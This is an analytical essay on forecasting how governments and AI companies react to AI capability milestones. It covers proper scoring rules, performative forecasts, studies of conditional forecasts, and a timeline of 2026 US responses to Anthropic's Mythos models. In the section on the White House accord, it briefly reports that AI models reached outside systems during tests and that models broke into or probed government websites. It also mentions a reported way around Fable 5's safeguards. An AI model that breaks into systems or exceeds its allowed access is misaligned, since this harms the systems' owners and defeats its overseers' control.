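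Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes having forecasters compete instead. A lone expert has a reason to favor predictable options. Suppose an agency wants to choose whichever of two testing programs is more likely to catch a dangerous model, and the true chances are 50% for the first and 25% for the second. An honest expert can expect a Brier score of 0.25. If the expert claims that the first program has only a 20% chance, the agency picks the second, and the expected score improves to 0.19. Hudson would score each of two experts on how far they beat the other. Steering the agency to an easier question then helps both equally, so neither gains by it.

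Hudson proves that if the experts all know the true probabilities, the decision maker using this rule ends up with the best option and an honest forecast for it. Experts have no reason to lie about the other options, but they earn nothing for getting them right. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) note in *Decision-Relevant Predictions* that nobody can check the accuracy of forecasts for actions not taken.

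Forecasters have less reason to lie in an ordinary Metaculus conditional pair on a milestone, because their answers are unlikely to affect whether Google DeepMind reports crossing it. They would be more tempted to lie in a pair on what would happen if Congress passed a particular law, especially if congressional staff were reading the forecasts.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A published forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If a prominent platform gave the testing law a 5% chance of passing, the law's supporters might campaign harder, and it might pass because the forecast was so low.

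In some situations no published probability can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a Covid-19 forecast that prompts social distancing and so prevents the predicted cases. For the testing law, suppose that a forecast of 50% or less sets off a campaign that is certain to succeed, while a higher forecast makes supporters complacent and the law certain to fail. The law's true chance of passing is then 100% in the first case and zero in the second.

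The sudden jump at 50% causes the difficulty. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, explain that if the true chance changes smoothly with the published forecast, at least one forecast must be correct. Suppose the true chance of a law is 40% minus 0.3 times the forecast. Publishing 10% makes the true chance 37%, and publishing 80% makes it 16%, but publishing 31% makes it 31%. More than one forecast can be correct. In their example of a newspaper that predicts a bank run, 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published, because readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the number.

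A forecaster may score better with an incorrect forecast even when only one forecast is correct. In the example where 31% is correct, a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by publishing about 34%, which lowers the true chance to 30% and makes the outcome slightly easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never the correct one, and errors of more than 5–10% were common in their simulations.

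Theorists disagree about how serious the problem is. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) concludes that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how predictions influence the data. The answer depends largely on what counts as accurate. In the example with a jump at 50%, a forecaster with many similar laws to predict could alternate between 49% and 51%. Half the laws would pass, matching the average forecast, but each individual forecast would be badly wrong.

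To affect the outcome, the forecast also has to reach people who will act on it. A Manifold market with seven traders, for example, is unlikely to change many votes in Congress. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that researchers must measure how much a published probability changes the outcome, because a change in price doesn't show that anyone responded to the price.

### What conditioning can and cannot repair

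Boeken and colleagues show that a forecast can be correct again if it is conditional on how people respond to it. In the example with the jump, the published number affects the law only through the campaign. A forecaster can therefore say that the law will pass if its supporters campaign and fail if they do not. Both statements stay true however the supporters respond.

This works only if the forecast doesn't influence the outcome in any other way, so conditioning on a capability milestone is usually not enough. Someone who reads that the law has a 5% chance after the milestone is reached can start campaigning whether or not it has been reached. Publishing a milestone-indexed forecast can therefore make it wrong, as with a calendar-indexed one, unless its condition also specifies the campaign.

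If supporters do campaign and the law passes, nobody can check whether it would have failed without them. Boeken and colleagues distinguish forecasts that are correct for conditions that can occur after publication from forecasts that are also correct for conditions that can't. They propose scoring the first kind by estimating the true frequencies from repeated cases. Their estimator for yes-or-no outcomes needs at least two cases of each condition that occurs, but an AI company can report the first crossing of a threshold only once.

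### When correlation is enough

An advocacy group that wants the testing law might be deciding whether to press Google DeepMind to report a crossing early. It needs the causal estimates from the first example, in which a report raises the chance of a law from 35% to 45%. If the group relied on the conditional probabilities, it would think that a report lowered the chance from 50% to 30%, and would not press the company.

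A lawyer at another AI company, who only has to prepare for whatever Congress does, should use the two conditional probabilities. If the report comes out in 2027, the right number is 30%, because the report is also evidence that regulation is light. The causal figure of 45% leaves out that evidence. If the lawyer already knows that the government has taken a strict approach, the table gives a better number, 70%.

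## How accurate have conditional forecasts been?

No published study seems to have compared the accuracy of forecasts tied to AI milestones with that of forecasts tied to calendar dates for the same institutional reactions. In a fair test, one group of people would forecast dozens of laws and company decisions both ways, and researchers would score the forecasts after most of the milestones and deadlines had passed. The closest studies test forecasts that either depend on something other than an AI milestone, such as an election result, or predict something other than an institution's reaction, such as economic growth.

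### Forecasts conditional on the 2020 election

In 2020 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of five US indicators from Hypermind, a forecasting company. For each indicator, forecasters gave one range of values assuming Donald Trump won that year's presidential election and another assuming he did not. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*, by a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, scores the forecasts for 2022. Trump lost, so only the second set could be scored.

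The scores compare the probability forecasters gave to the actual result with the probability they would have given it by spreading their forecast evenly over the permitted range. When a score is converted to a ratio, a value above 1 means the forecasters did better than an even spread. The last column of the table gives the difference between the average forecasts in the two branches, as a share of the permitted range.

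| Indicator | Probability given to the actual result, relative to an even spread | Gap between branches |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 7.4 | 7.5% |
| GDP | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| Rank in the World Happiness Report | 0.5 | 1.6% |
| Employment rate, ages 25 to 54 | 0.2 | 0.8% |
| Covid deaths | 0 | 8.8% |

Only the S&P 500 and GDP forecasts beat chance. The post's author guesses that these were easier because forecasters could extend a trend or use market prices. Anyone forecasting the testing law has no long trend or deep market to use.

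Forecasters expected the United States to rank 19.9th in happiness on average if Trump won and 18.4th if he lost. After he lost, it ranked 15th. The forecast was off by 3.4 places, more than twice the 1.5-place gap between the two predictions. Forecasters also expected 100,000 to 300,000 Covid deaths, but there were about 750,000, largely because new variants caused waves they had not foreseen. That error was about 13 times the gap between the Covid forecasts for a Trump win and a Trump loss.

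If forecasters can be wrong by 3.4 places about a rank, a difference of 1.5 places between two of their forecasts could easily be an accident. The post's author therefore puts little weight on either gap. One objection is that errors common to both branches cancel when we subtract one forecast from the other. New variants would probably have arrived under either president, for example. If each branch has an error with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between the two errors is ρ, then

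Var(error in the gap) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

If the errors in the two forecasts are unrelated, the gap between the forecasts is typically off by 1.4 times as much as a single forecast, but if the errors are perfectly correlated, the gap is exactly right however bad the forecasts are. If we take the observed misses as typical, the happiness gap is larger than its likely error only if the correlation between the errors, ρ, is above about 0.9. For the Covid gap, ρ would have to be above 0.997, which would mean that almost nothing the forecasters got wrong depended on who was president. Nobody can measure ρ here, because Trump lost and the forecasts that assumed he won can't be checked.

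A pair of conditional forecasts about the testing law has the same weakness. If forecasters' probabilities for laws of this kind are usually off by 25 percentage points, a ten-point gap between the two forecasts is weak evidence that the milestone matters, unless the errors in the two forecasts are closely related.

In the election forecasts, a change of president barely moved the predictions for GDP and employment, which also raises doubt about how much conditions matter. The post's author thinks these were poor questions for testing that, because presidents have little effect on growth, and points to Metaculus pairs with wider gaps. In 2023, forecasters there gave a 37% chance that the United States would restrict computing capacity before 2050 if AI reached roughly human level by 2040, and 22% if it did not. That pair is about an institutional reaction to a capability milestone, but it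 may not be scored until the 2040s.

### How many pairs would settle it?

The Conditional Cup on Metaculus has roughly 60 conditional pairs, which should provide a much larger sample than five questions, but I have not found a summary of the scores.

Even complete scores might not have shown whether conditions improve forecasts. One test is to compare the forecast for the branch that came true (the condition held or it didn't) with the forecast the same people would have given without knowing the condition. Suppose the condition is as likely as not, and forecasters correctly give an outcome 60% if it holds and 40% if it doesn't. Without knowing the condition, they would say 50%. Using the right branch improves the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24, but on any single question, luck shifts the difference in scores by about 0.1 either way. Averaged over 60 questions, the random error is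 still about 0.013, which is larger than the improvement. It would take roughly 400 scored pairs of conditional forecasts, all with 20-point gaps, for the improvement to be twice the random error.

The record on ordinary questions about AI has a similar problem. Metaculus reviewed 64 resolved yes-or-no questions on AI and found that its community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. When its staff ran simulations that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, the score still came out worse than 0.207 by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

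### Economists disagree about AI's effects more than its pace

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) shows how much uncertainty remains when forecasters assume a given level of AI capability. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey. They forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first with no condition and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. The scenarios range from slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant, to rapid progress, in which it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

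On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Their median forecast for annual GDP growth in the five years to 2030 was 2.5% without assuming any scenario and 3.3% assuming rapid progress.

To find out where the disagreement lay, Karger and colleagues divided the variance of the pooled forecasts. If Y is GDP growth and S is the scenario,

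Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

where E means the average. The first term is how widely growth could vary within a scenario, averaged over the scenarios. The second is how far expected growth differs from one scenario to another. Each term then splits again, into the uncertainty in each forecaster's own mind and the disagreement between forecasters. For the economists, the four parts were:

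| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labor force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will come | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will come | 0.3% | 0.2% |

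Disagreement between forecasters accounts for 16.4% of the variance in forecast GDP growth, and the rest is individual forecasters' own uncertainty. Of that disagreement, 98% is about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues contrast this with Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mainly disagree about how fast AI will advance.

If the same pattern holds for laws, specifying the milestone would reveal the disagreement about institutions but resolve little of it. Telling the economists which scenario would occur would remove only about 5% of the variance in GDP growth on average. It could even make them less certain. In the rapid-progress scenario, the standard deviation of growth rises from 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points because few economists are confident about how such an economy would behave.

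The survey asked about conditions in fixed years rather than when something would happen, so it may barely capture disagreement about timing. Two economists who expect rapid progress to arrive in 2032 and 2050 can both put a low probability on the rapid scenario by 2030. This helps explain why the result looks like the reverse of the earlier example, in which nine-tenths of the uncertainty about a reaction's date came from the milestone.

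The calculation also treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, so disagreement about which of them will come counts as disagreement about effects. The middle half of the economists gave slow progress anywhere from a 17% to a 60% chance, but the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart. A rough calculation from those figures adds one or two percentage points to the 0.3%, so disagreement about pace still accounts for far less than disagreement about effects.

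Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people who accept the same scenario may picture different technology. Some participants assumed that AI would be better at mental work and worse at robotics than the scenario described. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts to get a final sample of 121, so the participating experts were a small, willing minority.

The survey nearly allowed a comparison of the two forms of forecast on institutional reactions. Participants estimated how likely the United States was to adopt each of six policies by the end of 2026. The economists' median estimates ran from under 1% for a universal basic income to 15% for a "Manhattan Project" of federal spending on AI. Many participants wrote that rapid progress would make such policies more likely in the long run, but the survey had no question about the probability of adoption under each scenario.

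### A condition that came true five years early

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 strong generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 if large language models (LLMs) had specific capabilities. The outcome is a risk rather than an institution's reaction, but the conditions are the kind of capability milestones that a reaction forecast would use.

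In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if, by early 2026, AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the paper reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

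The participants had misjudged the date by five years or more, so the 0.3% was now outdated. Readers could correct for this by using the 1.5% instead, without asking the participants again. This is the best practical argument for conditional forecasts in any of these studies.

It is less clear whether experts should have kept the 1.5% estimate. Someone who held both estimates could have given the condition at most a 20% chance, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. News that the condition had been met would therefore have been a surprise, and it could have changed beliefs about more than timing. An expert might decide that AI is more dangerous than she thought, or that the test is easier than she thought and passing it means less.

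If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that will hardly help show whether 0.3% or 1.5% was the more accurate forecast. The evidence would favor the lower number by twenty to one only after about 250 years without one.

The study includes institutional reactions as conditions. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if AI companies also added protections against misuse and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. The participants estimated how much these reactions would reduce the risk, so a policymaker would still need a separate forecast of whether they would happen.

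### The record on capability dates

Forecasters were wrong about more than the virology test. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked a range of forecasts against 18 months of AI progress.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
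| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

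Todd was more optimistic than most about both tests, but his guesses were still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Events also moved only 70% to 90% as fast as the *AI 2027* scenario described. Forecasters were still underestimating progress in the summer of 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters then gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

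These misses may share a cause. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other forecasters hedged the same way, several rows of the table reflect a single mistake, and the error could go in the opposite direction if progress slowed.

Forecasts that tie reactions to calendar dates inherit errors of this kind. That favors milestones only if the lag between a capability and the reaction to it holds steady, and there is a hint in Todd's record that it may not. Capabilities arrived years ahead of forecast, but most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who predicted in 2025 that large economic effects would follow within a few months of a 94% score on FrontierMath would, so far, have been too early. An investor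 who tied the first interest rate rise to unemployment made a similar mistake in Britain in 2014.

### AI forecasters and conditional questions

AI systems have nearly caught up with people on ordinary forecasting questions. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

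The evidence on conditional questions is less encouraging. Alexander spoke to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, who had tested AI forecasters about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems of the time didn't seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. The staff expected gradual improvement, and thought in November 2026 that AI was still behind top superforecasters on them. This account is secondhand and gives no scores, but the institute is working on a fuller test.

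We can check a conditional forecast before the outcome is known by testing whether it is consistent with the forecaster's other answers. If a model assigns a 30% chance to a reported crossing, and a 40% chance to the testing law after such a report, it should assign 12% to both happening. If it assigns 20% instead, a trader could guarantee a profit by betting against its forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used that guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency in models such as GPT-4o. Models that did well on some of the checks, including those on conditional probabilities, also tended to have good Brier scores, with correlations above 0.9. But adjusting a model's answers to make them more consistent didn't make its forecasts more accurate, and even a perfectly consistent forecaster can be ill-informed.

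People fail such checks too. In the economic survey, between 11% and 21% of the economists' forecasts on each question were inconsistent. These forecasts gave rapid progress such a high probability, and such a wide range of outcomes, that the overall range could not have been as narrow as stated. Karger and colleagues note that the curves they fitted to the answers may have caused some of these contradictions. Superforecasters tended to have fewer contradictions than the economists, and the public had more.

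AI forecasters could in principle also help with confounding, because they can make far more forecasts than a person could. Alexander describes asking one for a separate forecast under every combination of ten yes-or-no background facts, such as whether the economy is already weak, for a total of 1,024 forecasts. At least one company does something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

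Conditional forecasts are difficult to check against the real world because only one course of events happens. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) instead used simulated worlds, which can be replayed many times. One was FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five computer-run civilizations compete. The researchers paused eight games at turn 60 and played each one forward 1,000 times with different random events. They gave 24 AI models a written report on the state of the game and asked for the probability of a later event. Then they revealed one fact about what happened after turn 60 and asked again. The right answer to the second question is the share of replays in which the event happened, counting only those in which the revealed fact was true.

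When the new fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. They were much worse at judging how far to move. On average, their second forecasts were no more accurate than if they had kept their first ones, and typically missed the right answer by about 34 percentage points. No model did better than a simple rule that ignored the new fact and used the average from the other games. That rule missed by about 25 points.

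Most of this error came from the models' poor estimates of how likely the event was in the first place, not from how they handled the condition. A forecaster who knew the event's true probability at turn 60 and ignored the condition would have missed by only about 12 points. A bad forecast of the testing law after a crossing could likewise come from misjudging Congress in general rather than its response to the crossing.

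The results may understate what AI can do because the researchers mostly ran the models at their lowest reasoning setting, and the written report left out part of the game's state.

The models did better with a simulated epidemic. Lee and colleagues asked them how many of 5,000 people would catch a disease over the following weeks if 25%, 50% or 90% of them received a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models were generally more accurate. Vaccination affects an epidemic through a well-understood mechanism, and the report supplied the details of how the disease spreads. No similarly well-understood mechanism connects an AI milestone to a vote in Congress, so the strategy game is probably a better guide to how well these models would forecast the testing law.

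## Do governments regulate when a capability milestone is reached?

In spring 2023, about 20 professional forecasters and experts on AI or AI policy spent two days forecasting how the United States and the leading AI companies would respond to AI. Metaculus ran the workshop, called AI Pathways, with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had recently published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most advanced AI development. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the median forecasts as fully authoritative.

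### Scoring the 2023 forecasts

One pair of conditional forecasts was about legal limits on how much compute a developer may use to train a model. Participants gave such limits a 30% chance by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% if it didn't. They reasoned that such a warning could win support for policies that were politically infeasible at the time.

The forecasts were conditional on an incident rather than a capability milestone. Metaculus defined a moderate catastrophe as a disaster, or several within 30 days, that led a senior official in the United States, Britain, France, Russia or China to express concern publicly. An event therefore counted only if a government had already reacted to it. Disasters that officials ignored fell into the other branch. Since those are the least likely to lead to new laws, the definition accounts for some of the 20-point gap.

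| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limits by 2025, after a moderate catastrophe | 30% | No limits | 0.09, or annulled |
| Compute limits by 2025, without one | 10% | No limits | 0.01, or annulled |
| Mandatory reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Depends on the wording | 0.72 or 0.02 |
| Joint promise by three of the largest AI labs to constrain development or deployment, before 2027 | 50% | Still open in early December 2026 | 0.25 either way |

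The United States did not limit training compute or ownership of computing hardware. Metaculus resolved a public question about hardware ownership, *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, as no. Only one of the workshop's two conditional forecasts can be scored, depending on whether anything qualified as a catastrophe. Either one would score well because the participants doubted that limits would come, but the score couldn't show whether a catastrophe would have tripled the chance of limits.

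The workshop's forecasts are also slightly inconsistent. Participants put the chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2030 at 80%. If that risk was the same every year, the chance by 2025 was about a third, which implies a 17% chance of limits on computing capacity by then. But participants gave only a 15% chance of such limits even by 2027. Different people probably answered the two questions, and with five or six people answering each, a mismatch of this size is unsurprising.

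The forecast on the three labs may also depend on a ruling. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to slow down, but Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk endorsed the idea without making similar commitments, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Metaculus also has a pair of questions on whether the US will limit compute before 2050, one assuming AI reaches roughly human level by 2040 and the other assuming it doesn't. In one copy of the pair, 52 forecasters put the chance of limits at 30% if AI reaches that level and 15% if it doesn't. Both figures are seven points lower than in 2023, so the gap is still 15 points. Forecasters' views of how much the milestone matters seem to have been steadier than their views of how likely limits are.

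### An order that came early and didn't last

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, about six months after the workshop. No AI disaster had preceded it. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring companies to report on the training of their most powerful models and share the results of their safety tests. At first, this applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

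Metaculus's summary describes the forecast event only as "required reporting of large training runs by 2026". On the plainest reading, the event happened almost two years early and the 15% forecast did badly, with a Brier score of 0.72. But President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If the requirement had to be in force at the start of 2026, the answer is no and the forecast did very well, with a score of 0.02. The answer might also be no if the question required a finished regulation, because the Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but never completed it.

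The choice between these readings changes the score by 0.70, far more than anything else in the table. A question writer could avoid the problem by asking separately whether the government will impose a requirement and whether it will still apply a year later.

The requirement ended because a new president took office, on a date set long before. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that by ending it, the Trump administration discarded tools designed to reveal the kind of risk it faced in 2026, including a system for collecting safety-test results.

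### Lags after Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release it to the public, but gave selected organizations access so they could fix their systems. The table counts days from the announcement.

| Kind of reaction | What happened | Date in 2026 | Lag in days |
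|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | The Treasury and the Federal Reserve meet US bank chiefs | April 7 | 0 |
| Meeting | The Bank of Canada meets Canadian banks | April 10 | 3 |
| Order | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI and security | June 2 | 56 |
| Order | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's newest models | June 12 | 66 |
| Voluntary deal | Anthropic agrees to terms and the restrictions end | June 30 | 84 |
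| Voluntary deal | Six companies sign the White House accord | September 29 | 175 |
| State statute | California enacts two laws on AI evaluators and auditors | September 9 | 155 |
| Federal statute | None by December 5 | – | More than 240 |

The fastest reactions needed the fewest people to agree. A Treasury secretary can call a meeting alone, but a federal statute needs both chambers of Congress and usually the president. No statute has followed in the more than 240 days since the announcement, but one still could. A forecasting question about whether a federal law will be enacted within twelve months of the announcement would stay open until April 7, 2027.

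The government moved less quickly than the zero lag for the first meeting suggests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the bank chiefs together at short notice, but many were already in Washington for an industry meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Anthropic had also discussed the model's hacking abilities with US officials before the announcement. *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) dates a press leak about Mythos to the end of March.

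Still, the capability prompted these meetings. The Bank of Canada held its meeting three days later, and the Bank of England was planning one. The three central banks work under governments with different election dates, so a shared political calendar can't explain the timing.

### Why the June order took 56 days

*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the order to Mythos. For a few weeks the White House seemed ready to go much further. On May 6, 29 days after the Mythos announcement, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was studying a process in which companies would release models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)).

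Officials disagreed about who should lead. People inside the administration told Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026, *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*) that Bessent thought the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure. The White House then planned a signing ceremony for May 21 and canceled it at the last minute. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI czar until March. Trump said publicly that he canceled the ceremony because he didn't want a "blocker" to the US lead over China.

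The draft would have let companies give the government access to their models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other partners. The final order cut this to 30 days, and Sacks then dropped his opposition, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). If Trump had signed on May 21, the order would have come 44 days after the milestone. A question on whether an order would be signed within 50 days of the milestone resolved no because of a delay unrelated to Mythos's capabilities.

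The order is also much weaker than Hassett had suggested. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) makes the early access voluntary and bars the use of the order to create mandatory licensing. CSIS concludes that worries about Mythos barely changed the administration's overall approach. Forecasters who expected officials to be equally alarmed could therefore have been right or wrong depending on whether they predicted "an executive order on frontier AI" or "mandatory testing."

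The order contains its own capability milestone. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Outsiders can't use this milestone as the starting point for a forecast unless the government or a developer announces that a model has reached it.

Mythos helped bring about the order, but most of the order's other instructions have calendar deadlines. The order gave agencies 30 days for several cybersecurity measures and 60 days, until August 1, to design the testing process and the voluntary framework.

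### The directive of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two successors to the preview. Mythos 5 went to selected organizations, and Fable 5, which had more safeguards, went to the general public. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

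Accounts differ on what prompted the directive. Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics, but that it believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In a demonstration the company reviewed, the technique exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. Just Security cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the government acted after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House.

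Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He wouldn't confirm or deny the report about Jassy (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. The Brennan Center notes that some people wondered whether the dispute had played a part in the decision, which the administration's allies deny.

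The directive was a reaction to something like an incident if the loophole prompted it, or to the model's capability and who could get access to it if Kessler is right. Outsiders can't judge between the two accounts without seeing the government's evaluation, but the timing suggests that wider access mattered more than the capability alone. Officials had known about the capability for at least nine weeks and had let selected companies use the preview, but they didn't impose the restrictions until three days after a version of the model reached the public.

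Release is therefore another possible starting point for a forecast's clock. Counted from release, the lag was three days instead of 66.

The department could act this fast because it used powers it already had. Kessler said that this kind of letter, which tells one company that it needs an export license, doesn't require the review by other departments that a license application does. The government also didn't wait for the testing process that Trump had ordered ten days earlier, which the Brennan Center notes could not yet have been in place.

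The department partly reversed the directive on June 26 and lifted it on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. OpenAI, which had received no such order, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

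The table lists Anthropic's agreement as a voluntary deal, but the company's best models were switched off while it negotiated. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process. Anyone writing a forecasting question about "mandatory" oversight would need to specify whether a voluntary scheme backed by this kind of threat counts.

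### The White House accord

The accord of September 29 came 175 days after the Mythos announcement. But during September, according to Lau and colleagues, officials and the public had shifted from worrying about cyberattacks to fearing a loss of control over AI systems. Around September 10, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which one of its models had reached outside systems during a test. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into or probed government websites in the United States and Australia. A researcher had publicly resigned from Anthropic, warning that companies were gambling with people's lives, and the resignation had gone viral.

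Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the accord Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The accord's wording supports this, since companies are to make sure that their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this provision to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The accord came less than three weeks after Anthropic's fourth disclosure.

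The capability still matters indirectly, because only a model that is good at hacking can break into outside systems during a test. Greater capability may have led to the incidents, and the incidents to the accord. A forecaster in April could have expected an accident like this, but would have had to guess when it would happen and whether the company would disclose it.

The accord calls for four layers of checks: internal controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, but Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the signers, told reporters it was only "a start". Earlier that month Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", so the accord is better evidence that he was under pressure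 than that he had changed his mind.

On December 3 the administration and the companies added deadlines to the accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. Forecasts of the next steps should now use those dates, regardless of which new models appear before then.

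### What ran on the calendar

The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive AI law to have taken effect so far, and its timetable consists of fixed dates. The EU set them all in 2024:

| Original date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on some uses of AI, such as social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for companies that make general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring, and fines for makers of general-purpose models |
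| August 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI built into products that already need safety approval |

The Act's compute threshold has no effect on these dates.

The EU later postponed the rules for high-risk uses. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, more than four months before Anthropic announced Mythos, mainly because technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. It proposed starting the rules a set time after the standards became available, and no later than December 2027 for one group of uses and August 2028 for the other. The start date therefore depended on a milestone, but the milestone was the completion of standards rather than an advance in AI.

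The timetable makes it easy to mistake a scheduled change for a reaction to Mythos. The date for fines on makers of general-purpose models fell 117 days after the announcement, but it had been fixed two years earlier. A question about whether "a major government will gain new powers to penalize AI developers within six months" of Mythos would have resolved yes because of that date.

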